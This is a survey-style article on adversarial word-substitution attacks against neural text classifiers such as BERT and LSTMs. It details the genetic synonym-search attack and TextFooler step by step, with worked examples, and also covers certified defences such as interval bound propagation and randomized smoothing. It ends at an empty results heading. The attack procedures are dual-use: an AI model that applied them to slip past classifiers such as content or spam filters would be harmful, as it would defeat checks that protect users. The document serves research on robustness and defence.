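# Word-substitution attacks on text classifiers and the move to generated sentences

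## Text classifiers, word vectors and adversarial examples

Text classification sorts texts into fixed categories, such as spam and legitimate mail, positive and negative reviews, or news topics. Neural networks do this well on ordinary writing, but since about 2016 researchers have been developing ways to produce text that these networks misclassify. An adversarial example is an input designed to cause a wrong prediction that a human reader would not make. Many attacks start with a real text (the source text) that the classifier under attack (the target model) labels correctly, and replace a few of its words with synonyms under rules meant to preserve meaning and grammar. Others rewrite whole sentences or compose new ones without a source text.

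The idea of adversarial examples came from computer vision. *Coordinated Robustness Evaluation Framework for Vision-Language Models* (2025) traces it to work by Szegedy and colleagues on image classifiers, which Papernot and colleagues extended to text. The extension was not straightforward, because the original definition does not carry over to text.

### From text to prediction

A neural classifier F computes one score per class for a text x. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the sum of the results. A sentiment model with a score of 2 for positive and 0 for negative gives 7.39 / (7.39 + 1), or 88% positive. The predicted label, F(x), is the class with the highest probability. To change the label in this example, an attack has to lower the positive probability from 88% to below 50%. An attacker who can read the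 probabilities can tell whether each substitution helps, and can keep one that lowers the probability to 71% even though the label hasn't changed yet.

Older target models include convolutional networks, which scan short windows of words, and LSTMs, recurrent networks that process a text word by word. The usual target after 2018 is BERT (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018), which is trained in two stages. In pre-training, on 3.3 billion words of books and English Wikipedia, the model learns to predict a selected 15% of the word pieces, most of which are hidden, from the words on both sides. A model trained this way is called a masked language model. Fine-tuning then adapts it to one task with labelled examples. Every input starts with a special marker, and the network's final vector at that marker, C, represents the whole text. Classification adds only a weight matrix W with one row per class,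 and the class probabilities are softmax(CWᵀ). In the smaller of the two BERT models, C has 768 numbers, so a two-class task adds 1,536 weights to a network of 110 million. Fine-tuning adjusts the new and existing weights together.

Researchers fine-tune a separate copy of BERT for each task, so "BERT" in a table of attack results can refer to several target models. Fooling the copy trained to classify film reviews is not evidence that an attack would fool the copy trained to judge grammar.

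### The tasks

Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018), in *GLUE*, combined nine existing English tasks into one benchmark, the General Language Understanding Evaluation. Three of them matter most here. In CoLA, the Corpus of Linguistic Acceptability, the classifier judges whether a sentence is acceptable English. Warstadt, Singh and Bowman (2018), in *Neural Network Acceptability Judgments*, took its 10,657 sentences from the linguistics literature and, where possible, used the judgments published there as labels. In MRPC, the classifier judges whether two sentences are paraphrases. Dolan and Brockett (2005), in *Automatically Constructing a Corpus of Sentential Paraphrases*, collected its 5,801 pairs from news reports. In MNLI, the classifier decides whether, given one sentence as a premise, a second must be true (entailment), must be false (contradiction) or could be either (neutral). Williams,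 Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, built it from 433,000 pairs in ten genres, from telephone calls to travel guides.

SNLI is an older dataset similar to MNLI, but it is not part of GLUE. For *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) created it by asking crowdworkers to write sentences about photo captions. The remaining datasets contain single texts. IMDB, available from Stanford's *Large Movie Review Dataset* page, consists of long, strongly opinionated film reviews. MR has 5,331 positive and 5,331 negative sentences from Rotten Tomatoes, according to Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for "rotten_tomatoes"*. Pang and Lee (2005) first used the data in *Seeing stars*. Yelp reviews and AG News come from Zhang, Zhao and LeCun (2015), in *Character-level Convolutional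 Networks for Text Classification*. An AG News item joins a headline to a short description, as in the Michael Phelps story reproduced in *A Multilingual Encoding Method for Text Classification and Dialect Identification* (2019).

| Dataset | Training items | What the classifier decides | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | 8,551 | Acceptable English or not | "many evidence was provided": unacceptable |
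| MRPC | about 3,700 | Paraphrase or not | "Charles O. Prince, 53, was named as Mr. Weill's successor", beside a version that adds that he was Weill's confidant: paraphrase |
| MNLI | 392,702 | Entailment, neutral or contradiction | Premise "I am a lacto-vegetarian", then "I enjoy eating cheese too much to abstain from dairy": neutral |
| SNLI | 550,152 | The same, on photo captions | Premise "A soccer game with multiple males playing", then "Some men are playing a sport": entailment |
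| IMDB | 25,000 | Positive or negative | "Two hours of my life that I would like back": negative (invented) |
| MR | 8,530 | Positive or negative | "light, cute and forgettable": positive |
| Yelp | 560,000 | Positive or negative | "The soup came cold and nobody apologised": negative (invented) |
| AG News | 120,000 | World, sports, business or science/technology | "Giddy Phelps Touches Gold for First Time": sports |

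Text length varies greatly between datasets. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019), which introduced the TextFooler attack, gives an average of 20 words for MR and 215 for IMDB. An attacker has far more places to make a change in an IMDB review, and far more surrounding text to hide it in.

Benchmark labels are less reliable than the scores suggest. Warstadt and colleagues had five linguistics doctoral students judge 200 CoLA sentences, and the majority verdict contradicted 13% of the official labels. The two judges of each MRPC pair agreed 84% of the time on average, under a deliberately loose standard for "the same meaning". Williams and colleagues had four more people label some of the MNLI pairs, and all five labels matched for only 58% of those pairs. None of these sentences had been altered, so when readers disagree with the label that an attacker assumes for an altered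 text, part of the disagreement may predate the attack.

### What makes an example adversarial

The standard definition has two parts. If y is the correct label of x, an altered text x′ is adversarial when

F(x′) ≠ F(x) = y, subject to Sim(x, x′) ≥ ε.

Sim is a similarity score, and ε is the lowest score the attacker allows. Jin and colleagues use this form. Yang, Wang and He (2022), in *Robust Textual Embedding against Word-level Adversarial Attacks*, instead set an upper limit on a distance, R(x, x′) < ε, where R is the share of words that differ. Any such rule is a constraint. Both formulas rely on the assumption that a text close enough to x still deserves the label y, but they don't measure whether human readers agree, which is the question of validity. *Tougher Text, Smarter Models* (2025) acknowledges this by calling its distance function a proxy.

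For images, the assumption that a small change preserves the correct label is nearly harmless. A pixel's brightness is a number, so an attacker can shift every pixel by an amount too small for the eye to notice, and a picture that looks the same to a person still shows the same thing. Words are discrete, so an attacker can't change one by a tiny amount, and readers can see any replacement (invisible Unicode characters are a rare exception). An attacker can still slightly change the numbers that represent a word inside the network, but the new numbers usually don't correspond to any word. *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing* (Roth, Gao and colleagues, 2021) explains that converting them back to an actual word may produce a conspicuous change or a different meaning.

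Changing one word can alter a sentence's meaning or make it ungrammatical. Roth and colleagues give the example of a doctor who recommends regular exercise, where replacing "exercise" with "medication" changes the advice. In CoLA, "Betsy buttered the toast" is acceptable and "Betsy buttered at the toast" is not. A classifier could well be right to change its answer on either pair. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020) therefore drops the requirement that changes be indistinguishable. It defines a successful attack as one that fools the model while meeting explicit constraints on meaning, grammar, overlap with the source and whether a reader would grow suspicious.

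### Putting numbers on meaning and fluency

An automatic attack may try thousands of texts, so it needs constraints that a program can compute. Most start from word embeddings. An embedding is a vector, a list of perhaps 200 or 300 numbers, that a program learns for each word from the contexts in which the word occurs. Cosine similarity compares the directions of two vectors u and v:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|).

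It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they stand at right angles and −1 when they are opposed.

Suppose that vectors had only two numbers, with "fast" at (4, 3), "slow" at (3, 4) and "swift" at (5, 0). Each has length 5. The cosine is (4×3 + 3×4) / 25 = 0.96 for "fast" and "slow", and (4×5 + 3×0) / 25 = 0.80 for "fast" and "swift", so the antonym is closer than the synonym. Real embeddings have this problem too, because people use such words in much the same contexts. Roth and colleagues list "fast" and "slow", and "east" and "west", among the pairs that sit near each other in GloVe, a widely used set of embeddings. A sentiment attack that swapped "good" for "bad" would fail, because the swap would change the correct answer along with the model's.

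Counter-fitting, which Mrkšić and colleagues introduced in 2016, adjusts trained word vectors to bring synonyms closer together and move antonyms further apart. In the toy case, it might move "swift" to (3, 4) and "slow" to (−3, 4). The cosine with "fast" is then 0.96 for "swift" and 0 for "slow", so an attack that allows any neighbour above 0.7 can no longer replace "fast" with "slow". A word's candidate set is the set of words that an attack may substitute for it. Yang and colleagues, for instance, allow at most eight neighbours within a fixed distance in counter-fitted space.

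Each word still has a single vector, whatever its sense in the sentence, so a good synonym for one use of "bank" may be absurd for another. One of two common remedies is to use a masked language model. The attacker hides the word and takes the model's top predictions for the gap as candidates. Roth and colleagues give the example "The technology accelerates rapidly", where "evolves" can replace "accelerates". The predicted word fits the context, but it need not mean the same as the original.

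The other remedy is to compare the whole texts. A sentence encoder turns each text into one vector, and the attack rejects a substitution if the cosine similarity between the original and altered texts' vectors falls below a threshold. Jin and colleagues use Google's Universal Sentence Encoder in this way and describe the result as an approximation of semantic similarity. The approximation is rough because, in a long review, changing one word may hardly move the vector, even if the verdict depends on that word.

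Fluency has its own stand-in, perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to a language model that predicts each word from those before it. For a text of n words,

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ log p(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁)).

If a language model gives each of four words a probability of 0.1, the perplexity is 10. Replacing one with a word of probability 0.001, while the others stay at 0.1, raises the perplexity to about 32. Low perplexity means that the wording is predictable, but not that the sentence has kept its meaning, and a correct but unusual phrase raises perplexity just as a clumsy one does. Some attackers instead check fluency with a classifier trained on CoLA, which is somewhat circular because such classifiers can be attacked too.

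### What the attacker can see, and how to keep score

An attacker with white-box access can see the target model's internals and use them to compute the gradient, which gives the direction in which a small change to a word's vector would increase the model's error. The dot product of the gradient and the difference between a new word's vector and the old one estimates the effect of that swap. A single backward pass through the network provides the gradients needed to estimate swaps for every word in the text. The estimate assumes that the error changes almost linearly between the two vectors, which can easily fail to hold when one word replaces another.

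Score access provides only the predicted label and its probability. The attacker can still find the important words, for example by deleting each in turn and measuring how far the probability falls. With label-only access, the attacker can't see the probability, and most single changes leave the label unchanged. The literature often calls both kinds of access "black-box", so the term alone does not indicate how much an attacker knew. An attacker without gradients can also train a substitute model and attack that, hoping that the target model will misclassify the same text, which is called transfer.

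Papers on these attacks often report four measures. Attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs for which the attack finds a text that changes the prediction and meets the attack's own constraints. After-attack accuracy is the target model's accuracy when those texts replace the originals. If a model classifies 900 of 1,000 texts correctly and the attack succeeds on 720 of the 900, the success rate is 80% and the accuracy drops from 90% to 18%. The share of words changed measures how much the attack edits a text. Three substitutions change 15% of the words in an average MR sentence and 1.4% of those in an average IMDB review. The number of queries is how many times the attack runs the target model, which matters when a real service charges for each request or blocks users who send too many.

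Because the first measure lets each attack set its own constraints, two success rates are comparable only if the constraints are the same. An attack with a lower similarity threshold has more texts to choose from, so it will succeed more often even if its search method is no better. For this reason, the documentation of TextAttack, a software library that reimplements 24 published attacks, advises against comparing them with their default settings.

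### Characters, words, sentences, and texts from nowhere

Researchers usually sort attacks by the size of the unit they change. Character-level attacks change characters within a word, such as turning "fantastic" into "f4ntastic". Word-level attacks most often substitute one word for another, such as "film" for "movie". Sentence-level attacks rephrase the whole sentence or add new ones.

Papers disagree about which level of attack poses the greatest threat, mostly because they differ on how reliably synonyms preserve meaning. *RTD-Guard* (2026) chooses word-level attacks as the most prevalent and threatening, arguing that spell-checkers catch character changes and that rewritten sentences drift from their original meaning. Yang and colleagues argued much the same four years earlier. Both works propose defences against word substitution, so this ranking helps justify their work. *Robustness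 in Both Domains* (2025) instead studies character changes, on the grounds that meaning is too hard to preserve when whole words change.

Sorting attacks by unit does not show whether they start from a source text, x. Word substitution and sentence-level rewriting both do, although a rewrite may change nearly every word and so needs a looser definition of similarity. Generation from scratch has no x to compare with x′, so the similarity threshold and the share of words changed no longer apply. The only remaining condition is F(x′) ≠ y, where y is the label the attacker intended the new text to have, and only a reader can confirm that this label is correct.

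A fooling sentence is a generated string of words that the model confidently puts in a class where it does not belong, such as a jumble that a CoLA classifier accepts as good English. A reader only has to confirm that the string does not belong in that class, because there is no original meaning to look for.

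## Genetic search over synonyms (Alzantot et al., 2018)

Early attacks on neural text classifiers changed few words but did not require the text to keep its meaning. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), in *Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks*, attacked an LSTM that labelled film reviews positive or negative. With white-box access, they computed the direction in which each word's vector had to move to lower the score of the current class. They searched a 10,000-word dictionary for the word that best matched that direction, regardless of its meaning. Changing about 9 words in an average review of 71 made the LSTM misclassify all 2,000 of its training reviews. In one of them, "I wouldn't rent this one" became "Excellent wouldn't rent this one". A reader can still tell that the review is negative, but also that something is wrong with it.

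Samanta and Mehta (2017), in *Towards Crafting Text Adversarial Samples*, used gradients to rank the words of an IMDB review by their contribution to the prediction. They worked down the ranking, deleting some adverbs, inserting others and replacing words. Their candidate sets included synonyms, misspellings that are real words, and words whose sentiment depends on the genre, such as "hilarious", which is praise for a comedy but not for a horror film. The attack cut a convolutional network's accuracy from 74.5% to 32.6%. Without the genre words, it cut accuracy to 57.3%. Some of this success came from changing the meaning, as when "a real winner" became "a real whiner" in a positive review.

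*HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) also used gradients, mostly to change single characters. When it replaced whole words, the new word had to have the same part of speech as the original and a cosine similarity to it above 0.8, and very common words were not replaced. With one or two substitutions per text, it produced only 41 adversarial examples, 2% of the test sentences that the model had classified correctly.

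Kuleshov, Thakoor and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples for Natural Language Classification Problems*, had far more success with looser rules. They took each word's 15 nearest neighbours in counter-fitted space and, for reviews and news, rejected any replacement that changed the text's probability under a language model too much. At each step, their greedy search tried every allowed replacement for every word and kept the best one, until the classifier was confident in the wrong class or half the words had changed. On Yelp reviews, an LSTM's accuracy fell from 95.3% to 24.0%, while random replacements from the same candidate sets left it at 94.5%. Crowdworkers labelled 93% of the original reviews correctly and 87% of the altered ones. Some replacements were still wrong, especially for words with several senses. In a news item about a terrorist group, "responsibility for shooting"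 became "responsibility for filming".

Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, treated the greedy attack and HotFlip as parallel work. Like the greedy attack, their attack took synonyms from counter-fitted embeddings and needed only the classifier's output scores, but it used a genetic search to choose substitutions.

### The number of possible texts

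Suppose that each word of a ten-word sentence has eight synonyms. Every position then has nine options, including the original word, so there are 9¹⁰, or about 3.5 billion, possible texts. A program that tried 1,000 a second would need 40 days to try them all.

Limiting the number of changes makes short texts manageable to search. If at most two of the ten words may change, only 1 + 10 × 8 + 45 × 64 = 2,961 texts remain. But in a 100-word text, the same 20% limit allows up to 20 changes, which leaves more than 6 × 10³⁸ possibilities.

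Real candidate sets vary in size because many words have no close synonym. Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, calculated that a typical IMDB review still has 10³¹ variants, and that the review with the most has 10²⁷¹.

A greedy search avoids testing every combination by choosing one replacement at a time. For a 100-word text with 15 candidates per word, it tries 1,500 texts at the first step. But it can miss two replacements that work only together, because neither looks like the best choice alone. A genetic algorithm keeps many partly successful texts at once and recombines them.

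### How the attack works

The basic operation is a routine called Perturb, which changes one word of a text. The attacker first chooses a target class, the wrong label that the model should give. Perturb then takes four steps:

1. It picks a word at random, favouring words with many close neighbours in counter-fitted space and skipping common articles and prepositions.
2. It finds that word's eight nearest neighbours and discards any at a distance of more than 0.5. The distance here is Euclidean, the length of the straight line between two vectors.
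3. A language model scores how well each remaining candidate fits the surrounding words. Perturb keeps the best four.
4. It puts each of the four into the text, runs the target model, and keeps the one that gives the target class the highest probability.

Only the second step protects the meaning, and it checks one word at a time. Unlike an attack with a sentence encoder, this attack does not compare the whole altered text with the source.

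The algorithm creates the first generation of texts by calling Perturb on the source text 60 times. Each text's fitness is the probability that the target model assigns to the target class. If the model already classifies the fittest text as the target class, the attack returns that text and stops.

Otherwise the algorithm builds a new generation. The fittest text goes through unchanged. To fill each of the other 59 places, the algorithm draws two parents, with probabilities proportional to their fitness. Crossover then combines them into a child by taking the word at each position from one parent or the other with equal chance. Finally, Perturb changes one word of the child, which is the mutation. The search gives up after 20 generations. (EFSG, a later attack, uses evolutionary search without the synonym constraint.)

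A small example shows how the parts fit together. The scores are invented, and the population is three texts instead of 60. The source is a negative review: "The plot was terrible, the actors looked bored and I left long before the film ended." The target model gives it a 0.08 probability of being positive, and the attacker wants more than 0.5. Three calls to Perturb produce these candidates:

| Candidate | Change to the source | Probability of "positive" (invented) | Chance of selection at each draw |
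|---|---|---|---|
| A | "terrible" to "horrific" | 0.25 | 50% |
| B | "actors" to "performers" | 0.15 | 30% |
| C | "film" to "movie" | 0.10 | 20% |

Each candidate's chance of being selected as a parent is its score divided by the total of the scores, 0.50. No candidate has scored above 0.5, so A moves unchanged into the next generation and the algorithm draws parents to fill the second place in that generation. Suppose it draws A and B. They differ at two positions, so a child has a one in four chance of inheriting both "horrific" and "performers". If it does, its score might be 0.36, higher than either parent's.

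Perturb now picks "bored", tries four replacements and finds that "tired" raises the score to 0.54. The algorithm fills the third place in the same way. At the next check, the model labels the second text positive, and the attack returns "The plot was horrific, the performers looked tired and I left long before the film ended." Three of its 16 words have changed, or 19%, just under the 20% limit that Alzantot and colleagues set for reviews. "Horrific" is as harsh as "terrible", but "tired" is a slightly different complaint from "bored", and several small shifts like this can add up to a larger change in meaning.

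Random choices at every stage keep the population varied but require many queries. With 60 texts, four trials per call to Perturb and 20 generations, an unsuccessful attack can query the target model about 6,000 times.

### Success rates and readers' verdicts

Alzantot and colleagues attacked two models, both small by the standards BERT soon set. The sentiment model was an LSTM with 128 units and 90% accuracy on IMDB. The SNLI model, which had 83% accuracy, added up the word vectors of each sentence, discarding word order, and passed the two sums through three more layers.

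The attack succeeded on 97% of 1,000 correctly classified IMDB reviews, shortened to 100 words each, and changed an average of 14.7% of the words. That success rate would bring the LSTM's accuracy below 3%. The attack succeeded on 70% of 500 correctly classified SNLI pairs and changed 23% of the words. It could alter only the second sentence of each pair, which averages nine words, so the 25% limit usually allowed two substitutions.

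In one review, the attack changed "terrible" to "horrific" or "horrifying" three times, "considered" to "regarded" and "kids" to "youngsters". The LSTM's prediction went from "negative" with 78% confidence to "positive" with 60%, although none of the five changes makes the review more favorable. In another review, changing "trite" to "petty" was enough to flip the prediction, but the model had started with only 50.5% confidence in "negative".

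As a baseline, Alzantot and colleagues applied Perturb repeatedly to a single text, without a population or crossover. This greedy version succeeded on 52% of the IMDB reviews and changed 19% of the words. The comparison shows that the population helps. It doesn't show that genetic search beats greedy search in general, because Perturb chooses the word to change at random, whereas the greedy attack of Kuleshov and colleagues compares replacements for every word before choosing one.

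The advantage also depends on being allowed many queries. In *Searching for an Effective Defender*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2021) excluded the genetic attack from their benchmark of defences because it was very slow and performed poorly in preliminary tests with a cap of 50 queries per word of the text.

Twenty volunteers then judged 100 of the altered reviews, all of which the LSTM had misclassified. Their responses matched the original label 92.3% of the time, which is good evidence that most of the reviews still expressed the same overall opinion. The remaining 7.7% would be easier to interpret if the volunteers had also labelled unaltered reviews, as the crowdworkers in the greedy study did.

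The volunteers also compared each altered review with its source on a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very different). The average was 2.23, close to the scale's midpoint of 2.5, though Alzantot and colleagues described the perceived difference as small. The volunteers evidently noticed the changes, even if they reached the same verdict on the film. Later researchers collected new human ratings of this attack's output.

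The study did not cover SNLI, where a near-synonym can matter more. A review contains many clues to its sentiment, so "daft" can replace "silly" without much harm, but the correct label of an SNLI pair may depend on a single noun. One successful attack changed "dress" to "skirt" and "cliff" to "ravine". The correct label stayed the same because the premise described a girl in shorts fishing at a pond, but the same changes could alter the label with a different premise. In another pair, the attack changed "signs of protest" that people were holding up to "signals of protest", which is odd English and arguably a different claim.

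Alzantot and colleagues also tried to train a more robust model. They made 1,000 adversarial texts from IMDB training reviews, added them to the training set and retrained the LSTM from scratch. It classified the added texts almost perfectly but resisted new attacks no better than before. They took this as a sign that the attack's output is diverse. Another possible reason is that 1,000 texts are only 4% of the size of the original training set, few enough for a network to memorise without learning anything general. Adversarial training did help in another study, where Li and colleagues raised a BERT classifier's accuracy under TextFooler from 19.1% to 38.6% by adding adversarial examples to its training data.

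### Proving that no substitution works

A defence that stops every known attack may still fail against a better search. Jia and colleagues therefore tried to prove that no allowed combination of synonyms could change a model's prediction on a given text. A text with such a proof is certified, and certified accuracy is the share of test texts that the model provably classifies correctly under every allowed combination.

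Jia and colleagues first had to define which combinations of substitutions were allowed. In the original attack, Perturb looks up neighbours of whatever word is now in the text, so it can replace a word, then replace the replacement, and move further from the source each time. When Jia and colleagues linked every word in a 50,000-word vocabulary to its neighbours, 19,122 words ended up in one connected group, which included "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible". They therefore fixed each word's candidate set in advance, from the source text, and allowed only one replacement per position. TextAttack's version of the genetic attack also does not change the same word twice.

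Checking 10³¹ texts one by one is impossible, so the proof tracks ranges instead. The method is interval bound propagation, which Jia and colleagues adapted from work on images. A two-word text, "fine film", is enough to show the steps. Suppose that "fine" may become "decent", that "film" may become "movie", and that each word has an invented vector of two numbers:

- "fine" (3, 1) and "decent" (2, 0)
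- "film" (0, 1) and "movie" (1, 1)

The first step is to find the lowest and highest value of each number in the word vector at each position. Whichever synonym the attacker picks, the first word's vector has a first number between 2 and 3 and a second number between 0 and 1. The second word's vector has a first number between 0 and 1, and its second number is always 1.

Next, the network computes with these ranges instead of single numbers. Suppose the model adds the two vectors. Adding the lower ends together and the upper ends together gives a range of 2 to 4 for the first number, a, and 1 to 2 for the second, b.

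Finally, suppose the model computes a score of 2a − b and predicts "positive" if the score is above zero. The score is lowest when a is as small and b as large as possible, which gives 2 × 2 − 2 = 2. This is above zero, which proves that the model predicts "positive" for all four possible texts.

The four texts actually score between 3 and 6, so the lower bound of 2 is correct but lower than necessary. It comes from pairing the low first number of "decent" with the high second number of "fine", and no word has both. When a proof fails, the model may therefore still be robust on that text, because the ranges may simply be too wide to show it.

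Real networks need a rule for each operation. For a function that only rises, such as the exponential, applying it to both ends of the range gives the new range. When two uncertain numbers are multiplied, as in an LSTM, the result lies between the smallest and largest of the four products of their ends. One pass through the network covers every combination of substitutions. The proofs for 1,000 IMDB reviews took 5 seconds, while the genetic attack took more than three hours.

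Ordinary networks produce ranges too wide to be useful, so Jia and colleagues trained models to keep them narrow. Their training objective was

(1 − κ) × ordinary loss + κ × upper bound on the worst-case loss,

where κ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of the proof. During training they gradually enlarged the ranges from a single point to their full size. They compared the result with ordinary training and with data augmentation, which here meant adding four randomly substituted copies of each training text. These are their IMDB results for a convolutional network:

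| Training | Accuracy under the genetic attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.9% | 0.1% |
| Data augmentation | 35.2% | 0.3% |
| Training on the bounds | 75.0% | 74.2% |

The true worst-case accuracy lies between the two columns. A stronger attack might push accuracy below the first figure, but no attack within the fixed candidate sets can push it below the second. For the network trained on the bounds, the two figures differ by less than one percentage point. On SNLI, the best certified accuracy was 72.7%. Training on the bounds lowered accuracy on unaltered text from 89% to 81% on IMDB and from 83% to 79% on SNLI.

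### Certificates for BERT, and newer work

Ranges widen as they pass through more layers. When *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) applied interval bounds to BERT, they were too loose to give any result. *SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) avoided the problem with randomized smoothing, which uses only the classifier's outputs. It makes thousands of copies of a text with random word replacements, runs the classifier on each, and takes a majority vote. The certificate applies to this vote, not to BERT's prediction on a single text.

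The proof relies on overlap. Each word has a list of up to 100 possible random replacements, and a synonym's list contains many of the same words. Swapping a word for its synonym therefore changes the random copies only a little, and the vote can't move far. Let qᵢ be the smallest overlap between the list for word i and the list for any of its synonyms, as a share of the list. If the attacker may change every word, the vote share of any class can change by at most

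q = 1 − q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ.

In the worst case, the correct class loses q and the runner-up gains q. The prediction is safe if the correct class leads by more than 2q.

Suppose that five words in a review have synonyms, each with an overlap of 98%, and that the vote is 90% to 10%. Then q = 1 − 0.98⁵ = 0.096, and the lead of 0.80 exceeds 2q = 0.19. With overlaps of 80%, q would be 0.67 and even a unanimous vote would not be enough. Since 5,000 random copies give only an estimate of the vote, Ye and colleagues subtract a further margin, about 0.05 for two classes, which limits the chance of certifying a text that is not robust to 1%.

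Ye and colleagues certified 87.35% of IMDB reviews with BERT. In their tests, TextFooler reduced an ordinary BERT classifier's accuracy from 91% to 20.1%. With a convolutional network, smoothing certified 81.16% and the interval method 79.74%. Amazon reviews, which have five classes instead of two, were much harder to certify. Smoothing certified only 24.92% of them, and the interval method 14.00%.

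Certified accuracies from different papers are hard to compare. The interval method scored 74.2% in its original tests and 79.74% in the SAFER tests, which used different synonym sets and a different sample of reviews. *Causal Intervention* (2022) reported 76.45% on IMDB and 90.58% on Yelp, the best in its own comparison, although its IMDB figure is below SAFER's. It also found that SAFER gained some robustness only by lowering clean accuracy from 96% to 82%, which it attributed to SAFER's random replacements connecting many words with unrelated meanings.

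More recent work limits how sharply a network can respond to a change in its input. Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026), in *S-GBT*, built on a 2025 method that bounds the network's slope. For each output i and input number j, Mᵢⱼ is an upper limit on how fast the output can change. S-GBT adds a limit on curvature, Tᵢⱼₖ, which controls how quickly the slope itself can change. If substitutions change input number j by δⱼ, output i changes by no more than

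Σⱼ Mᵢⱼ|δⱼ| + ½ Σⱼₖ Tᵢⱼₖ|δⱼ||δₖ|.

If the correct class still scores highest after the largest possible changes, no allowed substitution can alter the prediction. The curvature term does not tighten this guarantee. If M limits the slope everywhere between the original and altered inputs, the first sum is already a valid bound, and adding a second term can only make it larger. Any benefit has to come from training, where penalties on both M and T push the network toward smoother responses.

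The main results of Bouri and colleagues measure resistance to particular attacks, although the abstract calls them "certified robust accuracy". Their highest figure on Yahoo! Answers, a collection of texts in ten topics, is 90.7%, for a convolutional network. They tested 1,000 texts that the network had classified correctly, and this is the share it still classified correctly under one word-substitution attack. On the full test set, its accuracy without an attack was 63.3%, compared with 72.6% after ordinary training. Multiplying 90.7% by 63.3% implies that the network would classify about 57% of all texts correctly under the attack.

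Bouri and colleagues also ran the genetic attack on IMDB. It reduced the accuracy of ordinary convolutional and LSTM models to 2.6% and 1.6%, roughly in line with the 97% success rate reported in 2018. With S-GBT, the networks still correctly classified 83.0% and 85.6% of the reviews they had classified correctly before the attack.

All the certificates described here cover only substitutions from the chosen synonym sets. They don't apply if an attacker uses a word outside those sets, inserts or deletes a word, or rewrites the sentence. Li and colleagues objected that a defender can't dictate which synonyms an attacker will use. Of the certified defences they reviewed, only RanMASK didn't need to know the attacker's synonyms, and it performed best when the synonym sets were hidden from the defenders.

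A certificate's value also depends on whether the synonyms it covers preserve the correct label. A premise about a girl in a dress entails that she is wearing a dress, but not that she is wearing a skirt. If the candidate set for "dress" contains "skirt", a certificate for this example guarantees that the model will give both hypotheses the same answer, and so get one of them wrong.

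## TextFooler: greedy synonym replacement against BERT

The genetic attack needs thousands of queries partly because it picks the words to change at random. TextFooler, which Jin and colleagues introduced in 2019, first works out which words the target model relies on, then replaces them one at a time, starting with the most important. Like the genetic attack, it takes synonyms from counter-fitted embeddings and needs access to the model's output scores. Jin and colleagues aimed it mainly at BERT, which almost nobody had yet attacked on text classification. Researchers were still using TextFooler as a baseline in 2026.

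### Ranking the words, then replacing them

To find out how much a word w matters, the attack deletes it from the text X and runs the target model on what is left, X∖w. Let F_y be the probability of the correct label, y. If the model still predicts y, the importance of the word is the drop in that probability:

I(w) = F_y(X) − F_y(X∖w).

If the deletion makes the model predict another class, z, the attack adds the rise in the probability of z:

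I(w) = [F_y(X) − F_y(X∖w)] + [F_z(X∖w) − F_z(X)].

The extra term affects the word ranking only with three or more classes. With two, any deletion that changes the label lowers F_y more than any deletion that doesn't, so those words already rank first without the term.

The attack then removes stop words, such as "the" and "when", from the ranking. The list in TextAttack, copied from the original code, also contains "not" and "never", so the attack can't reverse a sentence by replacing its negation. For each remaining word, in order of importance, it goes through four steps:

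1. It finds up to 50 nearest neighbours in counter-fitted space with a cosine similarity above 0.7.
2. It discards neighbours with a different part of speech.
3. It puts each remaining candidate into the text and discards those that push the sentence encoder's similarity score below a threshold.
4. It runs the target model on the texts that are left. If any of them changes the label, the attack returns the one most similar to the source. Otherwise it keeps the replacement that lowers the correct class's probability most, and moves on to the next word.

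If no candidate lowers the probability, the word stays unchanged. The search is greedy and never revisits a word. It fails if it reaches the end of the ranking without changing the label.

Suppose the source text is a negative review, "A dull film with weak acting", and the target model gives "negative" a probability of 0.90. All the scores here are invented.

| Deleted word | Probability of "negative" without it | Importance |
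|---|---|---|
| weak | 0.42 | 0.96 |
| dull | 0.62 | 0.28 |
| acting | 0.84 | 0.06 |
| film | 0.87 | 0.03 |
| with | 0.88 | 0.02 |
| A | 0.89 | 0.01 |

Deleting "weak" changes the label, so its importance is (0.90 − 0.42) + (0.58 − 0.10) = 0.96. The attack starts with this word. Among the neighbours, "weakness" fails the part-of-speech check and "faint" fails the similarity check. Of the three remaining candidates, "feeble" lowers the probability of the original label to 0.71, "frail" to 0.66 and "flimsy" to 0.58. None of them changes the label, so the attack keeps "flimsy", which lowers the probability most.

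For "dull", the candidates are "boring" (0.55), "dreary" (0.46) and "drab" (0.41). The last two make the model predict "positive". "Drab" lowers the probability more, but the version with "dreary" is closer to the source, so the attack returns "A dreary film with flimsy acting". It has used 13 queries: one for the source, six for the ranking and six for the candidates.

### Similar to which text?

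Jin and colleagues' description of the third step differs from their printed algorithm. In the description, the attack compares each new text with the source. In the algorithm, it compares the new text with the current altered text, which already contains the earlier replacements. The two versions give the same result for the first replacement, but from the second onwards the algorithm measures only the latest change.

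If each version of the text is compared only with the one before it, small changes can add up to a large one. Suppose the minimum cosine similarity is 0.88 and each of three replacements turns the text's vector by 20 degrees in the same direction. Each version has a similarity of 0.94 to the one before, so it passes, but the final text is 60 degrees from the source, a similarity of only 0.50. Comparing each version with the source would have stopped the attack at the second replacement, where the similarity is 0.77.

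TextAttack has a setting for this choice, and its version of TextFooler compares with the previous altered text. Its threshold is equivalent to a cosine of about 0.88. It compares only a 15-word window and skips the check for shorter texts, so the six-word review above would get no sentence-level check. It also accepts neighbours with a cosine as low as 0.5, because its developers found that the original code used this value rather than the paper's 0.7. The library's version is therefore looser than the attack that Jin and colleagues describe.

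### Results against BERT

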